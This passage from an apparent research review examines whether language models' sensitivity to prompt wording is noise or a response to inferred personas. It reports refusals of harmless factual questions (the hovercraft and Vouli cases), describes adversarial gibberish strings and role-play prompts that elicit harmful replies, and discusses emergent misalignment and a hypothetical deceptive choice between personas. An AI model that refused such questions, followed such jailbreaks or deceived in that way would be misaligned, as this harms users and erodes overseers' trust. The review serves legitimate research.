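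Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activations while it writes. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reuses Chen and colleagues' extraction procedure unchanged and steers a 28-layer Qwen model at layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. It also describes preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning.

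A vector derived by telling a model to be evil may represent only that instruction. But the same vectors also matter when nobody gives the instruction, which is better evidence for the persona account. Marks and colleagues, summarizing results from Chen and colleagues, report that examples of a trait in the prompt and training data that displays the trait can both strengthen the corresponding vector. The persona selection model predicts this overlap because, under that model, training examples and context are both evidence about the same character.

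The overlap also appears in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it express harmful wishes about unrelated matters. "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (Wang et al., 2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o whose strength controlled much of the misalignment. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

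Marks and colleagues caution that representations a model inherits from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns later. If so, researchers will mostly find the inherited ones, and the evidence from all such findings will favor the persona account more than it should.

### The Assistant Axis

A single trait doesn't define a character, since a villain and a satirist may both be sarcastic. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) therefore mapped whole roles. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including consultant, teacher, ghost and leviathan. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model filtered out replies that did not express the role, and the team averaged the activations over the remaining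 replies. They also collected replies from each model in its normal state.

Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models: the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was close to the professional extreme, 3% of the full range from the edge. It was well inside the range on the other leading directions. They define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the fully played roles. This axis points in roughly the same direction as the first one.

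Steering along this axis changed how the models described themselves. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the team steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in the same direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. The team also tried 1,100 prompts that ask a model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a role. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful replies, usually because the model stayed on the topic but gave harmless advice.

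Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to the activations of two base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. This fits the claim that post-training built the Assistant out of helpful human characters from the training data.

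The experiment on ordinary conversations is the most relevant to whether context dependence is signal or noise. Three other AI models played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the tested models near the Assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three tested models steadily away from it, regardless of which model played the user. The simulated users were not trying to trick the models. The messages that moved a model furthest asked it to reflect on its own processes, demanded accounts of its inner experience, requested a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional vulnerability. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept it near the Assistant end.

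A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. So a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just written and less on its position a turn earlier, although the latest message itself reflects the conversation so far. If variation between contexts were only error around a fixed point, the content of a message should not predict it this well.

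Style may explain some of this. A model asked for ironic, spiritual prose writes ironic, spiritual prose, so an axis that separates bards from consultants may partly track style. But Lu and colleagues also found a link to behavior that style does not obviously explain. They had Qwen play one of the 275 roles and answer an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. The position of the first reply on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second replies. Position alone therefore explains about 15% to 27% of the variance, which leaves most of the differences between roles unexplained. For instance, angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

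The team also tried to hold models in place. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for how far the activations h must lie along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures the current position along the axis. If v has length one, the formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. Capping a band of middle-to-late layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller. It's still hard to see how the cap could work this well if the axis had no causal role in how context changes behavior.

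None of this shows that the formal wording of the expense question moves the model toward the role of an adviser, or that the casual wording moves it toward the role of a friend. The main directions along which roles differ account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies, and most of the rest probably reflects subject matter and sentence structure. A researcher could check whether each wording moves the model's activations near those for the corresponding role. If so, a circuit analysis might try to explain how that happens.

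### Errors in the simulation

Simulator and persona accounts do not treat every difference between replies as meaningful. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was true. Few people contradict themselves like this over simple arithmetic. Marks and colleagues suggest that the contradiction comes from the model's conflicting expectations about the Assistant. The model expects the Assistant to know arithmetic, but also to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about it, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

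Marks and colleagues explain some adversarial attacks in a similar way. Researchers can search for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests, and the strings they find are often gibberish. It's implausible that the gibberish is evidence about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues think it exploits a flaw in the network that corrupts the model's portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might change what a character in the book says. Once the flaw has made the reply begin with "Sure", the ordinary persona mechanism produces the rest, because a character who begins that way will probably go on to help.

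Sometimes the model seems to stop responding as the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replied with many lines of Python. Such brackets are common in code that calls a chatbot, and the model apparently continued the input as code. An account that mentions only the Assistant cannot explain this, but the simulator account easily can, because a program is also a source of text.

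Both views therefore include an error term but differ on what belongs in it. Someone who regards wordings as exchangeable counts the whole effect of formality as error. Marks and colleagues would count the effect of a stray string as error but not the effect of formality, because formality is evidence about who is talking to whom. Typos and odd spacing are harder to classify. They might corrupt the portrayal, or they might suggest a careless setting in which people give careless answers. Either could explain a drop in accuracy after a typo.

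### Inventing a character after the fact

If the model had recommended reporting more often in slang, a persona theorist could have said that slang suggests a younger and more idealistic speaker. If persona theorists can choose the character after seeing the result and call whatever remains an error, their account could fit any outcome. Marks and colleagues concede that it's often hard to tell whether a behavior is evidence for their model.

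One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a person who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious. If the training had left the model harmless, one could have explained that result too, by saying that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm and that the model had correctly inferred carelessness.

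The reply is that the prediction concerns a change from the model's earlier state, so malicious authors do not have to be in the majority. Suppose the model gives a malicious Assistant a probability of 1%, and a malicious author is five times as likely as a harmless one to write the code. The probability then rises to about 4.8%. The Assistant is still probably harmless, but it should respond maliciously more often. This reply is sound if malicious authors are more likely than harmless ones to write such code, and people could disagree about that before seeing the result. The code in that experiment contained vulnerabilities that nobody had asked for, which makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

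Other results are harder to reinterpret. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, in one case stating that the United States has 38 states. It is hard to argue that the old names suggest a modern author more than a 19th-century one. Marks and colleagues also describe inoculation prompting, in which the training replies contain the same insecure code but the user explicitly asks for it, and the broad misalignment disappears. The replies are unchanged, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves. A persona explanation accounts for it, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

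These are mostly explanations of results that researchers already had. Tice and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the idea directly. Their assistant behaved worse when they added more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the model's pretraining data, and better when they added descriptions of well-behaved ones. The correlation between a role's position on the Assistant Axis and later harmful replies is also a prediction, because Lu and colleagues measured the position before asking the harmful question.

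In the expense example, the objection applies to the adviser and the friend because the researcher chose them to fit two numbers. It is weaker if the researcher fixes the characters first and then predicts the answers to the second question. A failed prediction should then count against the pair. The researcher could always explain the failure by adding a third character, but each addition makes the next successful prediction weaker evidence for the theory. With one character for every context, the mixture can reproduce any set of answers but gives no prediction about answers in a new context.

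### Heavier post-training

In the persona account, a model's characters come from pretraining, so the account may describe models less well as developers put more effort into later training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, accepts that the account roughly fits today's models but expects it to fail later. It describes a simple form of reasoning in which a model drafts an answer, writes "wait", drafts another and then picks the best. The mechanisms for avoiding repetition and comparing drafts have little to do with character. A persona can still affect which drafts the model produces and which one it picks. If a baby blocks a robot's path to the coffee machine, a friendly character will not suggest kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea on seeing its consequences.

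Large-scale reinforcement learning improves this search by rewarding whatever solves the problem. It may eventually produce a system unlike anyone in the training data, and the essay argues that the model would then have no example of a kind, superintelligent character to imitate. Networks that learn chess or Go from scratch already behave in a goal-directed way without a persona.

The essay responds to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who had already considered whether heavier post-training would weaken their account. They think training tends to reuse what a network already has. Pretraining gives a model flexible machinery for producing many kinds of goal-directed characters, and post-training mostly trains it to converse as a helpful, knowledgeable person could, so adapting an existing character is probably easier than learning a new source of behavior. They cite one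 comparison in which fewer than 1% of a model's internal features were new after post-training. They also report an impression, without measurements, that their account did not become noticeably worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They accept that much larger training runs could change this, and cite small models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

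Personas may still shape a model's behavior even as its prompt sensitivity falls. Romanou and colleagues' most damaging paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to setting of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested on countries. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the two results are compatible. Reinforcement learning with an answer key rewards the same answer in every context, but it doesn't put that pressure on how a model ranks countries or whether it tells someone to report a coworker.

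Post-training could also leave every character intact and change how the model selects among them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a dishonest version of Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the deception is in how the model selects a character, p(c | x), and a researcher who tested Alice and Bob separately would find both honest.

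## When two prompts count as the same question

The two views of context dependence disagree about which prompts ask the same question. The obvious answer is that two prompts are the same if they mean the same, but there is an argument against it:

1. Variation in a score is error only if its cause is irrelevant to the construct.
2. Whether a cause is relevant depends on what the test is meant to measure.
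3. A model can use any token in its context as evidence about who is speaking and why.
4. So even if two prompts mean the same to the researcher, a difference between the model's answers may not be error.

A difference between a model's answers to two prompts isn't necessarily measurement error just because the prompts mean the same thing, though not every such difference is a finding.

### Errors that repeat

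Step 1 follows almost directly from the definition of measurement error, but it means that we can't tell error from signal just by whether the variation is random or repeats.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a set of personality questionnaires and risk tasks designed for people. A questionnaire on neuroticism mixes statements that point toward the trait ("I worry about things") with statements that point away from it ("I keep my cool"). They describe each response as

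response = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and k is +1 for statements that point toward the trait and −1 for the others. The term b is response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the statement, and ε is noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with a middling trait of 3 and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both statements. A questionnaire made up only of worry statements would describe that model as anxious, and one made up only of calm statements would describe it as calm.

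Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models on the five personality traits, compared with 9–16% among people. Each model's bias was also stable in size and direction, at least across questionnaires of the same kind. A pattern can therefore repeat reliably and still be error if the test is meant to measure the trait, so a persona theorist cannot defend an effect of context just by replicating it.

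### What the test is for

Step 2 is easiest to accept when a question has a right answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of clinical models, holds that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should not change the diagnosis. But the rewording could reasonably change how a model explains the diagnosis, since a patient who writes in medical terms may want a different explanation from one who doesn't.

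The expense question may have no right answer. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) discusses people whose values conflict and who have no principle for deciding between them. Someone who cares about both honesty at work and loyalty to a colleague may rank neither option above the other. If rewording the choice leads that person to switch options, neither choice is wrong. A consistency test would still count the switch as a fault, unlike a test for bad advice.

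Researchers often have not defined exactly what their prompts ask for. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of models that analyze gene data, used two similar prompts to request a ranked list of 20 genes from the same candidates. Each prompt produced a very stable list when repeated, yet for some models the two lists had almost no genes in common. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, as the paper acknowledges, so the models may have been sensitive to wording or may have followed two different instructions.

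### What a choice of words reveals

Step 3 is trivially true in one sense, because every token in the context can affect p(y | x). The more interesting claim is that wording is evidence about the speaker, even when it doesn't change any stated fact.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, define two descriptions as information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Many logically equivalent descriptions don't meet this condition. A cup that is half full is also half empty, but people more often say "half empty" when the cup was full before. McKenzie and colleagues explain that, likewise, a doctor who says that 85% of patients survive, rather than that 15% die, may be hinting that the treatment does better than the usual one. In one of their experiments, just over half of the participants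 thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording.

This inference isn't always possible. In a well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People choose the certain option more often when the outcomes are described as lives saved than when they are described as lives lost. McKenzie and colleagues point out that both options are worded the same way, so it's unclear why people would take "saved" as a reason to prefer one over the other.

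*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) provides a rough test with models. Six models that answer without extended reasoning faced similar choices and could open up to four of seven cards with further details. If the wording mattered only because it hinted at missing facts, supplying those facts should have removed its effect. The framing effect shrank in most models, but it fell within the study's 10-point threshold in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, and it clearly persisted in 10. The test is imperfect because most of the extra details counted against the gamble, but it suggests that a model may respond to a word without using it as evidence for anything that matters to the choice. The study also cites a finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

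Step 3 therefore shows what a model could be doing, but we would have to check whether it does so in a particular case. The possibility is enough to support step 4, which concludes only that meaning does not determine whether two prompts count as the same question.

### "The Unsampled Truth"

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's answer to a personality test comes from the character it is told to play and how much from irrelevant features of the prompt. They tested 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two questionnaires, one for the Big Five personality traits and one for darker traits such as narcissism.

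Each prompt had five components. The first was one of five personas, such as a 28-year-old who likes street photography and puts off reviewing her finances. The other four were the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the questionnaire item, and the symbols for the answer options (such as 1–5, I–V or A–E). Each of these four had five variants that the team treated as equivalent. Combining the components in every possible way gives 3,125 prompts for each item.

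The team compared the probabilities the model gave to the five answers under each prompt, using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. If the model puts all the probability on 3 under one prompt and on 4 under another, the distance is 1. If only half the probability moves one step, the distance is 0.5. On the Big Five questionnaire, supposedly equivalent prompts for the same persona and item differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model.

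The team then estimated how much of the variation each component explains. For a component k, R²ₖ is the share of the total squared distance between prompts that goes away when one compares only prompts with the same variant of k. The artifact share is

artifact share = ΣR²ₐ / (ΣR²ₐ + R²ₚ)

where ΣR²ₐ adds up the four supposedly irrelevant components and R²ₚ is the share explained by the persona. For most models and most items, the artifact share was above 50%. Larger models did better, but even at 14 billion parameters some items exceeded that level. Task instructions and option symbols usually moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did.

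The 50% mark is stricter than it sounds because it compares the persona with four other components combined. If all five explained the same amount, the artifact share would be 80%. With a share just above 50%, the persona could still matter more than any other single component, but such a share weakens the case for attributing the answers to the persona.

Schwager and colleagues also make a conceptual point that matters more for this dispute than the percentages. A personality test given to a person measures a personality that already exists, but when a model takes the test, the prompt both asks the questions and defines who is answering them. Nothing separates the words that describe the persona from the words that only administer the questionnaire.

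Schwager and colleagues call the equivalence of the five instructions "close to definitional", but a reader could reasonably respond to them differently. One announces a psychological evaluation, another a personality assessment, and a third tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description. People might well be more guarded in a psychological evaluation, and the third instruction gives the model a more explicit reason than the others do to rely on the persona.

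The persona rewordings are even less alike. In the original, the photographer sometimes procrastinates on financial reviews. In one supposed paraphrase, she has financial struggles and is under economic pressure, which could legitimately raise her neuroticism score. But persona wording was among the components that changed answers least, so this flaw probably did little to inflate the artifact share. The effect of option symbols is the hardest to attribute to a change in meaning, since Roman numerals have nothing to do with personality.

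The study is also limited because the team tested no large models and switched reasoning off. It uses the probabilities of the first answer token, which can disagree with what a model goes on to write. Hua and colleagues showed how much this kind of readout can exaggerate prompt sensitivity. In the larger Ministral models, over 30% of the probability at that position went to tokens that were not answer options. The two largest Qwen models put almost no probability on such tokens and still showed average distances of about 0.6, so stray tokens don't fully explain the distances.

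Paraphrasing can also affect scores less than a deliberate design change does. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tests models as stand-ins for people in psychology experiments. Paraphrasing the role, demographic details and instructions together changed scores by at most 13.3 points. Changing how the simulated participant was designed had a larger effect in all four combinations of model and study.

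### Giving people the same instructions

If wording variants are equivalent, people should respond to them in the same way. To test this, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, first sorted prompt changes into neutral ones, which they expected to have little effect on people, and sensitive ones, which they expected to affect people more. Neutral changes included synonyms, typos, capital letters and a different order of labels. Sensitive changes included new labels, added definitions, and requests for a justification or a confidence score.

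Five models labeled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion, with 100 replies to each prompt. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the sensitive changes shifted the answers more on average than the neutral ones. Part of this difference arose because some sensitive changes altered which answers were available. Individual neutral changes sometimes had larger effects than the sensitive average. For example, reversing the label order on the politeness task shifted Mixtral-8x7B's answers by 0.60 on a scale of divergence between distributions, compared with an average of 0.40 for the sensitive changes.

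Li and colleagues then gave paid annotators ten of the offensiveness prompts and ten of the emotion prompts, with each person seeing only one version per task. The average divergence from the original prompt was larger for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), mostly because only ten people labeled each text under each prompt. The divergence among people hardly varied from one wording change to another (a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for models), so the particular change seems to have mattered less to them.

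In statistical tests that pooled all the texts, 6 of the 10 sensitive changes detectably shifted people's answers, and so did 2 of the 8 neutral ones. The two neutral changes were a reversed label order on the offensiveness task and a misspelled label on the emotion task. With 18 tests, one of these could easily be a false alarm. Even so, sorting changes by intuition worked fairly well but not perfectly for people, and there is no reason to expect it to work better for models.

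### Five hard cases

**Answer labels.** The measurement-error view is stronger in the case of answer labels. If one version of a questionnaire labels its options A–E and another labels them I–V, with the same verbal meaning beside each, a reader can infer almost nothing from the difference. Letters might remind someone of school grades, but a person who picks A because it is the top grade, when it stands for "strongly disagree", has misread the scale. Capitalizing the labels had no detectable effect on Li and colleagues' annotators in either task, but on the offensiveness task it moved the five models by 0.11 to 0.45.

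Changing the labels on a scale can sometimes change the question. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, in *Rating Scales*, asked German adults to rate their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale was numbered from 0 to 10, 34% chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% when it was numbered from −5 to 5. A negative number suggests failure, whereas zero on a scale up to 10 may suggest only a lack of success. The numbers helped to define the question, so a model that responded to them in the same way would be interpreting it correctly.

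A typo may lead a reader to infer that the writer was in a hurry or is not fluent in the language. That could justify a shorter reply or simpler words, but if the typo changes the answer to a sum or another factual question, the change is error, whatever the model inferred about the writer. This doesn't hold when the typo alters the content, as when a dose of 10 mg becomes 100 mg. Typos in answer labels fall between these cases because they can make the options unclear. In Li and colleagues' study, they usually affected the models more than typos in the task description did.

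The word "please" can suggest a formal relationship or just a habit. It shouldn't affect a rating of whether a comment is offensive. Li and colleagues compared a plain command and a command with "please" against the same original question, and their distances from it never differed by more than 0.02. The error view is therefore right about this task, though the differences are too small for this to matter much. In a request for advice, several polite phrases together may signal a formal setting, which is closer to the contrast in the expense example.

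A user's stated expertise can reasonably change how a model explains an answer, but it shouldn't change the facts. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a short self-description by the user before questions with fixed answers and used a system prompt to tell the models to be objective. On a set of biomedical questions, Claude Sonnet 3 was right 40% of the time without a description, 48% when the description suited the question, and 18% when it was unrelated.

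Claimed expertise had mixed effects. On those biomedical questions, Sonnet 3 scored higher for users who claimed little authority than for those who claimed a lot (49% and 45%). On very hard science questions, it scored lower for users who claimed little authority (33% and 38%). Newer models in the study varied less, though even those are old by now.

The failures show that a model can treat context as evidence and still be wrong. One model, told that the user was a professional swimmer, declined to say who invented the hovercraft because the question did not seem related to the user's background. A model told that the user was a skilled safecracker refused to say which country calls its parliament the Vouli. A persona theorist can explain these replies well, since the model apparently inferred something about the conversation and acted on it. But if the construct is factual accuracy, the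 replies are still errors. Differences in vocabulary or in the number of examples, however, could be good responses to the same information.

The way a prompt conveys the user's identity also matters. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed a user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways and looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in 20 combinations when the user stated the attribute outright, 9 when the model saw a history of real conversations, and 1 when the system prompt included a name. They suggest that models take an explicit statement as a request to personalize the answer, which is a reasonable inference because people seldom state their age for no reason. A researcher who treats the six methods as interchangeable may therefore miss bias that a different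 method would reveal.

Adding "hypothetically" to the expense question suggests that nobody is about to report anyone. A reader could reasonably answer more freely, or discuss the principle and leave out the practical risks. The word changes the question if the researcher is studying how the model advises people with a real decision to make, but it should make no difference if the aim is to test whether the model understands the company's expense policy.

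*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that telling a model what kind of question it faces has a related effect. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain option for both gains and losses. When the prompt named it, the model chose that option 99.4% of the time for gains but 37.5% for losses. The effect was even larger on newly invented scenarios, so the model was not just recalling a textbook figure. It may have learned that experiments of this kind are supposed to show a difference. Averaging the named and unnamed versions would hide this effect, and this case favors the persona view. But the result for the named version is poor evidence about how the model handles risk when the prompt mentions no experiment.

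### Morally irrelevant stories

People's moral judgments also respond to things that seem beside the point, such as background noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for something similar in four models. They placed a short story in front of a moral choice, with the word "Later" between them. The story might describe a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. The measure was

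p(a_f) / (p(a_f) + p(a_v))

where a_f is the action that follows a moral rule and a_v is the action that breaks it.

Unpleasant stories lowered this figure the most. In Llama-3.2-3B, they lowered it by an average of more than 30 points compared with no story, even in scenarios with a clearly preferable action, such as deciding whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But every kind of story lowered Llama's score, so comparing unpleasant stories with neutral ones gives a better estimate of the effect of unpleasantness. In that comparison, the largest average drop in any model was roughly 10 points. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, often showed no significant effect.

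Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made two of them more sensitive. Letting them reason reduced the effect without removing it. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3-4B noted that the user had an untidy roommate, so the user might be in a bad mood, which might affect the decision. This suggests the model was predicting what a person in that state would do, although the test was meant to find out which action the model would choose.

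On the simulator account, a model trained on human text should behave this way, because people in stories behave worse on bad days. That makes the behavior understandable, but a foul smell is still no reason to abandon an injured person. A model's likeness to people can suggest where it learned a response, and can show that a supposedly neutral change to the prompt is not neutral. But it can't show that the response is appropriate, because people are also swayed by things they would call irrelevant.

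Shaw and colleagues had to judge which stories were morally irrelevant. They removed those about events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from an ordinary duty. They acknowledge that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual".

### Excusing any result

If what counts as error depends on the question, a researcher with an embarrassing result might change the question. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with what a user asserts), comes close to this problem. Qwen3-8B chose the target answer in 70.8% of 48 cases with one wording in the Ghanaian language Twi, but in only 4.2% with a paraphrase. *AfriSyCo* concludes that wording is part of what the evaluation measures and not merely noise. That may be true, but we can't tell from the two percentages what the paraphrase conveyed to the model. Without knowing that, we can't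 rule out that the model failed to understand one of the prompts.

What counts as an error depends on the construct being measured, but it isn't a matter of taste. Once a researcher says that a test measures factual accuracy, refusing to name the inventor of the hovercraft is an error, and a story about swimmers doesn't change that. The danger is that a researcher will choose the construct after seeing the answers. Li and colleagues avoided the same danger by sorting their changes into neutral and sensitive before collecting any answers, so the misspelled label could count against their expectations.

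McKenzie and colleagues add that anyone defending a framing effect as a sensible inference must show that speakers choose the wording under particular conditions, and that those same conditions justify the listener's response. They apply this requirement to their own theory, and accept that nobody has met it for choices between a sure option and a gamble.

A listener should also stop drawing an inference when the basis for it disappears. Leong (2018) reports an experiment in which speakers and listeners competed. The speakers' wording no longer reflected the facts it normally reflects, and the listeners no longer drew different conclusions from different wordings. A similar test could tell a model that a coin toss determined the wording of the question. If the wording still had its full effect, that effect would be harder to defend as an inference about the speaker.

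For the expense claim, the researcher would have to decide what the test measures before collecting the 400 replies. If it measures whether a company's chatbot applies its reporting policy to every employee, slang is irrelevant, and the 50-point gap is a serious error. If it measures how the model's advice depends on its apparent relationship with the user, the gap is the result. The researcher may choose either, but choosing the second to avoid the charge of inconsistency means no longer presenting 55% as the model's general willingness to report a colleague.

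## How to tell a stable response to context from noise

A researcher who treats the 50-point gap as the result still has to show that the model responds to style in a regular way and that the gap isn't a quirk of four prompts. Personality psychologists have faced a similar problem for about a century, because people behave less consistently across situations than common sense suggests.

### The person–situation debate

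In the 1920s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. His daily records included how much of the time each boy talked at meals and how much he played alone. If some boys are simply more outgoing than others, those who talk a lot at meals should also seek company elsewhere, but the average correlation between situations was about 0.14.

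Walter Mischel reviewed decades of such results in a 1968 book and argued that psychologists had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Many psychologists took it as an attack on the idea of personality itself. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls that the argument over whether persons or situations matter more lasted into the early 1980s.

The most common reply to Mischel was to average over situations. If single situations correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between totals over two sets of n comparable situations as

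nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With Newcomb's average correlation of 0.14 between situations, the reliability of a boy's average score over 21 situations is 0.77. So the boys could differ reliably in how outgoing they were overall, even though a boy's behavior at meals did little to predict his behavior in any other single situation.

Mischel did not dispute that averages are useful, but he thought they left something out. Suppose one man is aggressive toward people he has power over and friendly toward people who have power over him, while another man does the reverse. Their average aggression may be the same. If each man keeps to his pattern, averaging removes a real difference between them rather than measurement error.

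*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports a test of this idea at another summer camp. Observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how they behaved in five situations: when a peer teased them, when a peer approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then scored each child relative to the other children in the same situation. This removed the differences most children share, such as being more aggressive when teased than when praised, and left only each child's own pattern.

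They calculated each child's pattern twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two. If the remaining variation had been error, the correlations would have averaged zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child was far more aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive when a peer was friendly.

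Mischel and Shoda call such a pattern an if–then signature (if an adult warns this child, then the child lashes out). The correlations are consistent with a lot of noise, and Mischel accepts that much of the variation between situations is random. Later work has found similar differences between people. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, statistical models that let people differ in how they respond to situations fit better for 28 of 40 associations in a laboratory and for all 45 in daily life. Some researchers treat a response to a situation as a trait. *Dynamic Personality Science*, a journal editorial, gives the example of task-contingent conscientiousness, which is how much more conscientious a person becomes when a task gets more demanding.

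### A level, a response and noise

Whole Trait Theory, which the psychologist William Fleeson helped develop, makes room for both the average and the variation. It treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extravert has many quiet moments, but a higher average than an introvert. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write behavior in this spirit as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

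where τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. In the expense example, τ is 55%, s is +25 points for formal prompts and −25 for casual ones, and ε is what remains: +2 and −2 points for the formal wordings and +4 and −4 for the casual ones. When the researcher treated all four wordings as exchangeable, the whole deviation of each prompt from 55% counted as error. Here most of it belongs to s. Unlike τ, the 50-point difference between the two values of s doesn't depend on the mix of styles.

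A situation profile is a repeatable pattern in how behavior changes from one kind of context to another. In the equation, the values of s(X) form a situation profile if they recur. Mischel and Shoda used a stricter definition, since they also removed whatever all the children had in common. Doing the same for a language model would require comparing it with other models. If every model recommends reporting more often in formal prompts, the pattern doesn't distinguish any of them, but it is still part of each model's situation profile as defined here, and predicting what a model will do requires knowing about it.

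### Four tests of a situation profile

Four behavioral tests can separate a situation profile from noise.

| Test | In the expense example | What failing would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The effect exceeds sampling variation | The gap is more than ten standard errors | There is no effect, or there were too few replies to detect it |
| It recurs on a fresh run | Collect 400 new replies to the same prompts | The first result was a lucky pick, or the model or readout has changed |
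| It carries over to new items | Ask about other workplace dilemmas in both styles | The effect belongs to these particular prompts and not to style in general |
| A hypothesis fixed in advance predicts its direction | Predict, before collecting replies, that formal prompts raise reporting | The pattern may be real, but the researcher has misunderstood what causes it |

A fresh run adds little when an effect is ten standard errors from zero and the model's weights have not changed. It is much more useful when a researcher has picked the largest of many effects, because the size of that effect is usually partly due to chance.

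The test on new items is harder to pass. Suppose the researcher writes 12 new dilemmas and, as predicted, the model recommends reporting more often in the formal version of 10 of them. If style made no consistent difference, at least 10 of the 12 would match the prediction about 2% of the time. If the researcher had not predicted a direction, at least 10 of 12 in either direction would have counted, and the probability would be about 4%.

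A response can pass all four tests even if it is inappropriate or the readout is faulty. If the software that sorts replies failed to recognize slang such as "yeah, rat him out" as a recommendation to report, the gap would be large, recur, carry over to new dilemmas and have the predicted direction. The response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in personality questionnaires could pass too.

### Rephrased alignment evaluations

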